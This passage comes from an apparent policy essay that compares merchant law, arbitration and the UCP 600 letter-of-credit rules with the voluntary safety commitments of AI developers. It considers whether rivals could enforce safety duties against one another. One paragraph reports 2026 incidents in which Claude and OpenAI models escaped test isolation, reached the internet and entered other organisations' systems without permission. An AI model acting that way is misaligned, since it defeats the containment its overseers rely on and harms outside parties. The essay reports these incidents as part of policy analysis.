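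Goldman's followers had to say what this law contained. Lord Mustill, an English judge and a prominent critic, could list only about twenty principles in 1988. The German law professor Klaus Peter Berger identified 39 in 1999 and around a hundred by 2010. In *History & Modern Evolution of Transnational Commercial Law*, he now puts the number on the Trans-Lex website at more than 140. The longer list answers part of Mustill's criticism, but it is not necessarily more useful. Cuniberti picks out a principle against insisting on "undue formalism without any good reason", which would hardly help a company predict the outcome of a case. Cuniberti also cites a scholar who could not find a single rule unique to lex mercatoria.

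The French arbitrator Emmanuel Gaillard avoided having to list the rules of lex mercatoria by treating it as a method. Arbitrators would compare the national laws connected with a dispute and apply the solution that most of them shared, on the theory that this would surprise no party. The method always produces an answer, but a company would need advice on several countries' laws before it knew what it had promised. Schultz (2008), in *Some Critical Comments on the Juridicity of Lex Mercatoria*, separately examines lex mercatoria as a method, a set of rules and a supposed legal system. The distinction is useful because evidence for one is often no evidence for the others. For example, arbitrators certainly use Gaillard's method, but this is not evidence of an independent legal system, because the method relies on national laws.

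Stone Sweet, a political scientist, defends the idea of a separate system on different grounds. He argues that companies have built a private system of government for cross-border trade, with its own contract law, competing arbitration houses and a growing body of precedent, as arbitrators publish their reasons and follow earlier awards. In his view, states have adapted to this system more than it has adapted to them. Yet he also calls it "parasitic on state authority", because it relies on states for enforcement. The sceptics would agree that it relies on states, and would add that states could change the statutes that permit it.

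### What companies choose, and whether losers pay

Supporters of lex mercatoria also argue that self-regulation of trade is more efficient than regulation by states, according to Max-EuP's *Lex Mercatoria*. If so, companies that have the choice should be using it. Cuniberti examined the ICC's annual reports on 8,911 requests for arbitration from 1999 to 2012 and found that the parties had chosen non-national rules in 148 of the contracts, or 1.7%. About half of those contracts used the United Nations convention on sales of goods, a treaty between states. Excluding them leaves less than 1%. The parties had chosen a governing law in 80 to 85% of cases, and it was nearly always a national one.

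Little has changed since. Choice-of-law clauses appeared in 95% of the ICC's 2025 cases, and 1.7% of contracts referred to anything other than national law, a category that again includes the sales convention. In Queen Mary University of London's *Global survey reveals corporate choices in international arbitration* (2010), 40% of respondents used English law most often and 17% used New York law. The ICC figures cover only contracts that led to a dispute at one institution. Cuniberti suspects they overstate the use of non-state rules, since vague rules probably cause more disputes. Either way, the figures contradict Stone Sweet's statement that traders increasingly select lex mercatoria to govern their contracts.

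Christopher Drahozal, an American scholar, suggested that would-be arbitrators keep writing about lex mercatoria to advertise their knowledge of foreign legal systems. Cuniberti accepts this and adds two theories. The first is that arbitrators gain discretion from vague rules and avoid applying an unfamiliar country's law, which may not be what the parties hired them for. The second is that organisations that sell model contracts, including the ICC, save money if they do not have to adapt each contract to every national law. Torsello (2025) rejects explanations of this kind and proposes a functional one based on comparing legal systems. Torsello also observes that arbitrators now tend to rely more on codified texts than on unwritten custom. The dispute about motives is hard to settle from confidential awards, but it doesn't affect the finding about the companies.

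Losing parties usually comply with awards without enforcement proceedings. In 2008 Queen Mary University of London found that 84% of the corporate lawyers it surveyed had seen the losing side comply voluntarily in more than three-quarters of their arbitrations. Only 11% of cases needed enforcement proceedings, according to Mondaq (2008). But 40% of the companies had negotiated a settlement after an award to avoid the time and cost of enforcing it abroad, and a winner who settles for less has not received full compliance. Mistelis, in *The Settlement-Enforcement Dynamic in International Arbitration*, reports that enforcement usually took less than a year and that 44% of companies recovered the full amount.

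The 2025 survey, based on 2,402 questionnaires (White & Case, 2025), also found that losing parties generally comply with awards, private companies more so than states. Both surveys rely on the recollections of people who use arbitration or earn a living from it.

The figures also don't show why losers pay. A high rate of voluntary payment fits the argument in *One More Time With Feeling* that arbitration can work without the state. It fits the opposite view equally well, because every loser in these surveys knew that a court could seize its property. States comply less often, and their property is harder to seize, which suggests that the threat of seizure matters at least somewhat.

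### What a safety award would need from courts

If one AI developer took a rival to arbitration, the rival could not block the tribunal by staying away, and courts in most countries would have to respect the award without retrying the case. Developers would do best to follow the grain trade and write detailed safety rules under a named national law, instead of leaving arbitrators to look for general principles.

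Some features of arbitration suit the wheat trade better than AI safety. Arbitration is usually confidential and gives outsiders little chance to take part, which Bristows' *Insights from the 2025 QMUL International Arbitration Survey* describes as at odds with the demands of public-interest disputes. Awards are also final, so if arbitrators wrongly clear a dangerous model, no court can overturn the decision merely because it was wrong.

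Most commercial awards require a payment, which a court can collect wherever the loser has assets. To enforce an award that tells a developer to halt a training run, a court needs power over the people or computers involved. American and English courts can turn such an award into a court order and punish disobedience as contempt, while French courts can impose a fine for each day of delay. But a court in a country where the developer has only a bank account could do little to stop the training. The agreement would therefore depend heavily on courts in the developers' home countries, where political pressure to protect them is strongest.

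In the United States, the Convention takes effect through Chapter Two of the Federal Arbitration Act. That chapter excludes agreements entirely between American citizens unless they have a reasonable connection with a foreign country, such as performance abroad. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic alone could fall outside the Convention, though the Act's domestic rules would still support arbitration. If the agreement covered foreign data centres or had a foreign signatory, the Convention would probably apply. The United States also applies the Convention only to relationships that its law considers commercial. A safety agreement between companies that sell AI models should qualify, but it would be sensible for the contract to state that the relationship is commercial.

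Britain matters because Google DeepMind is in London and London is a popular seat for arbitration. English law allows an appeal on a point of English law unless the parties exclude that right, which they do if they adopt the ICC's rules. Developers worried about a mistaken award might prefer to keep it. The EU has no single court for enforcing awards, so a winner would go to the courts of the member state concerned, perhaps Ireland, where several American developers have their European offices. Those courts could refuse on public-policy grounds to enforce an award that breached EU competition law.

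China joined the Convention in 1987 and, like the United States, limits it to commercial relationships and to awards made in other member states. Companies surveyed in 2008 considered China, India and Russia the countries most hostile to enforcement, according to the Law Gazette's *SURVEY*, but that finding is old and reflects only the companies' impressions. A Chinese court that wants to refuse a foreign award now needs approval from higher courts, up to the Supreme People's Court in Beijing. This makes it harder for local judges to protect a local company, but it also gives the Supreme People's Court the final decision. If an award ordered a leading Chinese developer to stop work at an American rival's request, that court could refuse enforcement on public-policy grounds, and no international court could overrule it under the Convention. American courts have the same power over awards against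 American developers, so each side would have to sign without knowing whether the other's courts would refuse enforcement.

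## How trade rules are written, and what AI developers have promised so far

Grain arbitrators can settle a dispute over protein content because the contract specifies the level and the trade has agreed how to measure it. Arbitrators of AI safety would need similarly precise rules. AI developers have signed at least five joint texts on safety since 2024, but few of the clauses are precise enough for an arbitrator to apply.

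The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which also runs the arbitration service in Paris, has written good examples of precise private rules. Its Incoterms set out whether the buyer or the seller pays for freight and insurance, and which of them bears the loss if the goods are lost or damaged in transit. Its Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits, now in its UCP 600 edition, governs letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a seller who hands over certain documents.

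### Paying for wheat by reading papers

Suppose the Romanian seller won't ship its wheat until payment is certain, and the Egyptian miller won't pay for wheat that is still in a Romanian warehouse. They write "CIF Alexandria, Incoterms 2020" into their contract, which adds several pages of duties to it. The seller must arrange and pay for transport and insurance to Alexandria, but the risk passes to the miller once the wheat is on board, so if the ship sinks, the miller bears the loss and claims on the insurance.

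They also agree on a letter of credit. The miller's bank in Cairo issues one that names the amount, the latest shipping date and the documents it requires, and states that UCP 600 applies. The rules bind the parties because the credit expressly adopts them, and the parties may change or exclude any of them. The documents might include an invoice, a bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the cargo) and a certificate from a named inspection company that the wheat contains at least 12.5 per cent protein.

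After loading, the seller sends these papers to the bank, where a clerk has at most five banking days to compare them with the credit. Under Article 5 banks deal with documents, not goods, so the clerk does not inspect the wheat. If the bill of lading is dated even one day too late, the bank may refuse to pay, but it must list all its objections in a single notice. If the papers match, the bank must pay, even if the miller's own laboratory later finds only 11 per cent protein. That complaint goes to the grain arbitrators.

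The drafters tried hard to spare the clerk any judgment. If a credit contains a condition but names no document that would prove it, Article 14 lets banks ignore the condition. Bankers also did not want to decide who was competent, so if a credit asks for a certificate from a "competent" or "independent" inspector without naming one, Article 3 allows anyone except the seller to issue it.

Mistakes are still common. Surveys before the last revision of the rules suggested that banks rejected about 70 per cent of presentations of documents at the first attempt. In a 2000 article, the American law professor Ronald Mann examined 500 letter-of-credit transactions and found mismatches in almost three-quarters of them, yet the buyers nearly always waived the fault and let the bank pay. A buyer can be lenient because it gives up only its own protection, but an AI developer that overlooked a rival's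 missing safety test would be giving up protection that belonged mostly to outsiders.

Documents can also be false. In *Sztejn v. Henry Schroder Banking Corporation*, a New York case of 1941, a buyer who had ordered bristles from India alleged that the seller had filled fifty crates with cow hair and rubbish, then obtained documents that matched the letter of credit. The court let his suit to stop the payment go ahead. UCP 600 has no rule on fraud and leaves it to national law, so even this very self-contained system relies on courts when fraud is alleged.

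### Who drafts the rules

The ICC published its first rules on letters of credit in 1933 and the first Incoterms in 1936. Acceptance was slow, and British banks did not adopt the credit rules until the 1962 revision. Work on UCP 600, a later revision of the credit rules, began in 2003. A small group of specialists wrote the text, advised by a consulting group from more than 25 countries, and worked through over 5,000 comments. The ICC's Banking Commission approved the text in October 2006, and it took effect in July 2007.

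Some of the changes removed wording that people had argued about. The previous edition gave banks a "reasonable time" of up to seven banking days to examine documents, which left room for disputes about whether six days was reasonable. The new edition set a flat maximum of five. Incoterms changed in a similar way. Until 2010, under several of the shipping terms, the risk passed to the buyer when the goods crossed the ship's rail, so lawyers could argue about who bore the loss if a crate fell while hanging above it. Since then, the risk has passed only once the goods are on board.

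Between revisions, the Banking Commission publishes opinions on questions that banks send in, so practice can develop without a new edition. Traders name the edition they adopt, so a contract that refers to Incoterms 2010 keeps the 2010 rules.

Bankers have the largest part in drafting the credit rules, and the rules reflect their interests. Under Article 34, for example, a bank that examines a forged document is not responsible for the forgery. Importers and exporters may object to this, but they can write a different term into their credit or pay in some other way.

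The ICC did more than record what merchants were already doing, despite the word "customs" in the title. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein tested the idea that trade rules record existing practice in *The Questionable Empirical Basis of Article 2's Incorporation Strategy* (1999). She read the records of American trade associations in hay, grain, textiles and silk, which had tried to write down their customs in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Many supposed trade usages were not uniform. Merchants in the same association disagreed about the meaning of common terms and about routine practices, and the associations often had to choose a rule rather than record an existing one. These records probably exaggerate the disagreement, since merchants had little reason to debate practices they all followed. Still, Kadens and Sachs found something similar for the Middle Ages.

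This is fairly good news for AI developers. They have little settled custom to write down, but many of the trades that ended up with detailed codes seem to have had little either. Those trades had a committee that could choose a rule, and members who would accept it even if they had voted against it.

### What the developers have signed

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. None of the later texts goes that far. But each company chose its own threshold, and some published nothing by the deadline of February 2025. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models,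 counted twelve companies with published frameworks by the end of 2025.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to attack or misuse them, and dangerous new capabilities. The Forum described the agreement but did not publish its terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether one member could enforce it against another. It looks more like a contract between competitors than any of the public declarations do, but it requires less of the members than those declarations.

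The most prominent text is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into computer systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor should check again, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

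These measures are sensible, and the signatories had already put several of them into practice, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. The accord's wording is weak, however. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin compares it with the security agreements he used to negotiate for the US government with companies involved in foreign investment. Those agreements had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and Martin says a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could prove such statements false. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies undertake to meet regularly to establish standards.

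Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports that nobody announced any means of enforcing it, and quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta describing it as a start (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open (Londono 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

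In December the companies added dates to their promises. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each has until 31 December to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

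Reports differ on whether these deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says they are, citing the news site Semafor. But the Semafor passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) refers to "official deadlines" under a "nonbinding accord", and Stan also reports that the pledges remain voluntary. LaCasse's description is therefore probably a mistake. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

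The dates do make part of the accord more like a letter of credit. A signed engagement letter from December would prove that a company had hired its auditor in time. But no single document could prove that the company's models never break into other people's systems, so a bank clerk following UCP 600 would have to ignore that condition. The clerk would also accept any auditor except the company itself as "independent", which is much too loose a standard for a safety audit.

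The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The developers that signed it commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. An inspector could test whether a shutdown mechanism works, but the declaration contains no rule on when a developer has to use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, points out that it also sets no shared limits on risk. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which requires nothing of them in countries without such standards.

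Two governments have published different versions of the declaration, so even its text is hard to be sure of. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments and ten companies, with a note that the statement is open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated the following day, lists nine governments and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Only the Dutch version includes "verification" among the urgent priorities. These differences matter little in a diplomatic statement, but a trader would want to know which version the other party had signed.

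The Dumfries House Principles, from early December, are the most general of these commitments. King Charles III had invited AI developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The ten principles include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping humans in control of them. Others concern prudence, fairness and human dignity. An arbitrator could hardly find a company in breach of the prudence principle without first defining what prudence requires, which the text does not do.

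| Text | Signatories | Duty | Who checks | Cost of breach | Where a dispute goes | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCP 600, for comparison | Parties to any credit that adopts it | Pay if the documents match | Bank clerks | A seller with faulty papers may go unpaid; a bank that wrongly refuses still owes the money | Courts, arbitrators or an ICC expert panel | Yes, as part of the credit |
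| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Sixteen companies at first | Publish a safety framework; hold back models above its threshold | Mainly each company itself | Criticism | None named | No |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (March 2025) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Share information on flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Not public | Not public | Not public | Unclear |
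| Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Adopt four layers of controls and audits, with dates since December | Internal team, hired auditor, board committee | None stated | None named | No |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Nine or ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | Disclose risks; support evaluation; be able to shut models down | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" | None stated | None named | No |
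| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Follow ten general principles | Nobody reported | None reported | None reported | Unclear |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all five. More important for the comparison with merchants, the public texts create no duties that one company owes to another. The miller can bring a claim because the seller promised the wheat to the miller. In the Joint Commitment, the signatories declare instead that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". If Google failed to hire an auditor, OpenAI would have no claim against it. A company that lied in public about its audits might face claims from its shareholders, but a rival that had slowed down because it relied on those audits would get no compensation.

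### The planned Standards Authority

The companies may soon have a body that can write more exact rules. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are basing the body on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers.

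Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays press reports that the Authority, whose name is tentative, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, so they now plan to begin without federal oversight. In late September they hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They were still considering candidates for chief executive, and nobody had explained what the Authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

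The six signatories of the White House accord have to hire their auditors by 31 December, quite possibly before the Authority can certify any. In that case, each company will have chosen its own auditor and agreed its own terms of reference. The companies will have a say in whether the Authority later sets a stricter test of independence, which may require some of them to start again.

Smaller developers object to the arrangement. The head of the Canadian company Cohere accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and wrote that the real dispute was over who writes the rules and who gets to take part. Bankers' influence over UCP 600 lends this complaint some support. If three companies wrote the tests for everyone, they could easily choose tests that suit their own models, perhaps without meaning to. But a drafting committee without them would lack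 much of the relevant knowledge. The ICC addressed this problem by having a small drafting group that had to deal with comments from a great many outsiders, and the Authority could do the same.

### Why a threshold for danger is harder to settle than a shipping date

AI developers do not agree on when a model becomes dangerous, whereas a ship's master knows when the wheat is on board. In the 2025 versions of their frameworks, OpenAI asked whether a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, while Anthropic asked whether it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use biological weapons. Google DeepMind looked at how much additional harm to expect from attackers with low or medium resources. A model could meet one of these thresholds but not another. The different wordings reflect a disagreement about whether would-be attackers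 mainly lack knowledge, which a model can supply, or practical laboratory skill, which is harder to learn from a screen.

A company also cannot always tell whether its model has crossed a threshold the company set. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. That decision was cautious and probably good. But a less cautious rival with equally unclear results could have released its model with weaker safeguards, and an arbitrator would have had trouble calling that a breach.

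Tests for AI models also become obsolete as the models improve. Since 1883, chemists have measured the protein in wheat by Johan Kjeldahl's method, which works from the nitrogen content. Cheats can defeat that test, as American importers learned in 2007 when suppliers in China added nitrogen-rich melamine to wheat gluten, but wheat does not get better at passing it over time. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated its cybersecurity tests, meaning that the model did too well for the tests to measure further progress. A contract that named those tests would have needed an amendment within months.

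A rule that every model must pass its tests in isolation would have to define isolation, and in 2026 several leading companies found that their own definitions were inadequate. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. Deutscher notes that in OpenAI's case, the model bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

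Developers can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. It removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks and moved it to other policies. It also added a clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

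That clause resembles a rule in many legal systems that lets a buyer withhold payment if the seller fails to deliver. A developer might likewise reasonably refuse to be the only one following a burdensome rule. But OpenAI alone decides whether its competitor's safeguards are comparable. Under an agreement between developers, arbitrators could decide instead, and they would hear from the accused competitor before any developer relaxed its safeguards.

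Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its guarantee for new models went further, since it removed a promise instead of making it conditional. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, now makes such changes visible. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks, follow them, and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. This makes it riskier for a company to ignore its framework, though not to weaken it.

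### How much voluntary standards can do

Mueller and Yoo would not be discouraged by a list of pledges like this one. They distinguish standards from broad principles, which in their view offer little guidance on how to build or use AI in practice. By their definition, a standard specifies an interface, a test procedure or a way of organising a company's work, and it usually comes from a standards organisation with its own rules on voting and participation. The Dumfries House text does not meet that definition. They also warn against the "nirvana fallacy", the economist Harold Demsetz's term for rejecting a workable arrangement because it falls short of an ideal one. The fair comparison is with existing government regulation, which has its own failures.

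Mueller and Yoo say that market forces drive the adoption of standards, but their examples favour that conclusion. The USB-C connector, the web language HTML and the HTTP/2 protocol all mainly solve coordination problems, as UCP 600 does, so companies follow them without an inspector. Market forces discourage adoption when following a rule would lose a company several months of sales.

Their strongest example for AI safety is ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It governs a company's own conduct and costs money to follow, yet companies adopt it, largely because business customers ask their suppliers for a certificate. Something similar may be starting in AI. Deutscher mentions a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large corporations. If enough customers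 refused to buy from developers without such a certificate, a voluntary rule could become binding in practice. But customers are most likely to insist on protections that benefit them, such as data security, and have less reason to pay to reduce the risk of a biological attack on someone else.

Mueller and Yoo argue that private bodies can revise their rules faster than legislatures can, but they concede that detailed specifications become obsolete sooner and are harder to maintain. UCP 600 took more than three years to write. AI developers would need something quicker, perhaps a short main text that rarely changes and a technical committee that replaces the tests every few months. Developers would then be accepting rules they had not yet seen, so the committee's membership would matter even more.

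Some safety rules would fit this approach well, and the format of an incident report is the closest to a trade term. Developers could agree on what counts as an incident, which facts to give, and how many hours a company has to send them. The signatories of the Paris Call already recognise the value of classifying incidents consistently. A dated form would show whether a company had met the deadline. A duty to report embarrassing incidents would fit less well, because a company gains by keeping quiet.

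Security baselines also look promising. A contract could require two employees to give separate approval before anyone copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and an auditor could certify that the system enforces this. Such rules are a burden, but developers already want to protect their most valuable property from theft. Shared test methods would help too. They could specify how many attempts a model gets, what tools it may use, and whether testers remove its safeguards. Agreement on method would not settle what score is too high, but it would let arbitrators compare two companies' results.

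A delay before release is a harder case, even though the rule can be as clear as a shipping date. If every model had to spend sixty days with outside evaluators, a receipt from the evaluators and the date of public release would show whether a company had waited. But the company could still use the model internally meanwhile, and clear drafting would not remove the temptation to release early. Martin writes that developers will slow down only if safety violations cost them more than racing ahead.

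A rule to stop training has that problem and is also hard to draft. The parties would have to define a training run and decide whether the ban covers further training of an existing model or small experiments with a new design. They also disagree about which threshold should trigger the ban, and would have to settle on one. Compliance would be hard to prove, too. A wheat seller can show a carrier's receipt for what it loaded, but no one issues a similar document showing that a company did not train a model.

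## Consent: who is bound, and who bears the risk without having signed

Even a well-drafted rule binds only the companies that agree to it, and an award binds only the parties that agreed to arbitrate. Similarly, only the parties to a contract generally have rights and duties under it, a limit that English-speaking lawyers call privity.

Courts sometimes hold a company to an arbitration clause it never signed, for instance because it took over the signatory's business. But they do this only to companies closely connected with the contract, which would not include an unrelated competitor. AI developers should still name their subsidiaries in any agreement. Otherwise a signatory could argue that the subsidiary that trained a model was not bound.

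The limit does little harm in the wheat trade, because the buyer and seller bear most of the loss. If the Romanian wheat has too little protein, the Egyptian miller produces poor flour. A baker who buys it can claim against the miller, and the miller can claim against the seller, so the loss passes back by contract to the company responsible. If the wheat is poisonous, the people who eat it rely on food-safety law and ordinary courts, not on the grain arbitrators.

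### A skipped test and a hospital

Suppose several AI developers, including A and B, promise one another to give outside evaluators sixty days to test every new model before release. A releases a model after ten days. Criminals find a weakness in its safeguards that the evaluators would have found with more time. The criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die.

B can bring a claim against A under the agreement, but the hospital and the patients' families cannot, since they are not parties to it. They can sue A in an ordinary court, but they would probably have to prove that A owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the deaths. An arbitration between A and B might produce the evidence they need, but it would usually be confidential.

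B's own loss is much smaller and harder to measure. If B had a comparable model waiting, A had fifty days to win customers that B might have won. But B may have gained customers after the attack, when A's reputation suffered. Contract damages normally compensate the claimant's own loss, so B could not collect money for the deaths the breach caused, and might receive a modest sum or nothing.

B may not want to bring a claim against A, which could counterclaim and ask the arbitrators to examine B's test records. The two may also do business together, as Google does with Anthropic, a competitor it has invested in. If the case became public, legislators might regulate both companies. B might prefer to accept a payment, or an understanding that A will overlook B's next late test. Commercial parties often settle like this, and it rarely matters to anyone else because only their own money is at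 stake.

Rivals sometimes report each other. American companies regularly challenge competitors' advertisements before the advertising industry's own review body, because a misleading advertisement costs them sales. If A released a model early, B might have the same motive to report it. If A skipped a test on a model it uses only internally, B would not lose any customers right away, although the model could be just as dangerous.

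### Developers outside the agreement

The criminals could also have used a model from a company that never signed. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. Many of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download and adapt them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional advisory commission, reports that most Chinese developers publish their weights. By March, Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

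Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen, a Chinese model, on American servers. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 daily exchanges with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. Customers who dislike the signatories' prices or delays can therefore switch to a non-signatory's models without negotiating a contract that could include a safety duty.

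This is evidence that customers move to save money, not that they would move because of a safety rule. The companies wanted cheap, adaptable models for work such as customer service and coding, and a sixty-day wait for the newest American model might hardly affect that choice. The committees' chairmen were also arguing for a national effort to build American open-weight models, which gave them a reason to stress how widely Chinese models had spread.

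The danger grows as the free models improve. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found in September that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete tools for breaking into computers about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview, an American model, had been considered too dangerous for general release. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing. If signatories delayed a model like Mythos for much longer than five months, criminals might use the free alternative. Customers who left during the delay might not return soon, since DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

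Chinese developers do not refuse every safety pledge. Zhipu, for example, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. But Zhipu is now on the US Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the company. American signatories to a joint agreement would therefore need legal advice before sharing technical information with it.

An open-weight developer that did sign would have to meet its duties before release. Arbitrators could order it to stop distributing a dangerous model, but the developer could not recall copies already downloaded. Anyone can adapt and rename those copies and build them into other products, whose users may never learn where the model came from.

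Some companies may not exist yet when the others sign. When researchers leave a developer to start their own company, their former employer's promises do not bind the new company. The signatories could invite newcomers to join, but a newcomer has a reason to stay out until it has caught up with them.

### Giving outsiders a claim

The most useful model for letting outsiders bring claims comes from human-rights disputes. *The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration* (Center for International Legal Cooperation, 2019), drafted by a team under Judge Bruno Simma, adapt UNCITRAL's commercial arbitration rules to cases in which a business has harmed people. *Salient BHR issues in The Hague Rules on BHR Arbitration* (Ratner and Kriebaum, 2025) explains that the rules had to work for claims by victims as well as by other businesses, whether the parties consented before or after the dispute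 arose. But the rules still require consent, which their introduction calls the "cornerstone" of this kind of arbitration.

An annex to the Hague Rules contains a clause in which the signatories "irrevocably consent" to arbitrate claims by a defined class of outsiders. Developers could define that class as anyone injured by a model that a signatory released in breach of the testing rule. The hospital could then bring a claim against A, or ask to join a case that B had started. If the arbitration agreement gave outsiders the right to join, the arbitrators could not refuse to let the hospital join merely because its presence might prejudice A or B. However, the law firm Clark Hill notes that whether a claimant can invoke a third-party right may depend on the contract's exact terms.

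This clause suits a factory better than an AI model. The workers in a factory are known, and under the Bangladesh Accord on garment factories, unions could bring claims. A cyberattack or an epidemic involving an AI model could injure millions of people in many countries. Arbitrators under the Hague Rules can hear similar claims together, but according to the official commentary, this will not solve every procedural problem when there are very many claimants. Few developers would volunteer for liability on that scale. Most outsiders would also find out about a skipped test only after it had harmed them, if at all.

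A public-interest claimant would avoid some of these problems. The developers could give a non-profit organisation or a public safety institute the right to bring a claim whenever a signatory broke a rule, without having to show any loss of its own. The Hague Rules allow states and civil society organisations to be parties. Arbitrators can order a party to do what it promised and to guarantee that it will not repeat the breach, and can add a penalty for disobedience where the law permits. The claimant could therefore ask for the missing fifty days of testing, with the model off the market in the meantime, and would not need to calculate damages. Developers might agree to this because it would expose them to far less liability than claims from millions of people would.

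Such a claimant would need protection from the companies it is meant to challenge. It would achieve little if A and B could end its case by settling with each other. If the developers funded it year by year and chose its director, it might become as forgiving as B. Fixing its funding several years ahead and having outsiders choose the director would help. The claimant would also need a right to see test records, since it could hardly bring a case over a skipped test it didn't know about.

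### Opening the hearing to the public

UNCITRAL (2014) sets transparency rules for claims that foreign investors bring against states under investment treaties. They require public hearings and publication of the main documents, including the award. Outsiders may ask to make a written submission if they disclose who they are and who helped pay for it, but the arbitrators decide whether to accept it. Business secrets stay private, and a state may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Where a treaty applies the rules, the investor and the state cannot agree to drop them unless the treaty permits it.

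The Hague Rules borrow much of this text but let the parties opt out, and the annex supplies a confidentiality clause for that purpose. Arbitrators may also drop the transparency rules on their own initiative if all the parties are commercial and the dispute involves no public interest. They could hardly find that a dispute over a skipped safety test involves no public interest, but developers could write confidentiality into their agreement from the start. Governments can impose openness in investment cases through the treaty, whereas developers would have to impose it on themselves unless a government made it a condition of supporting their agreement.

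If the case between A and B were public, the hospital would learn that A had broken the rule and could decide whether to sue. A secret settlement would also be harder once people knew about the claim. Some evidence would have to stay secret, such as exactly how the criminals got past the model's safeguards, because publishing it would help others do the same. Public hearings would do the most good if a public-interest claimant could also bring a claim, because there would be no hearing if B never brought one.

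### Pressure from suppliers and customers

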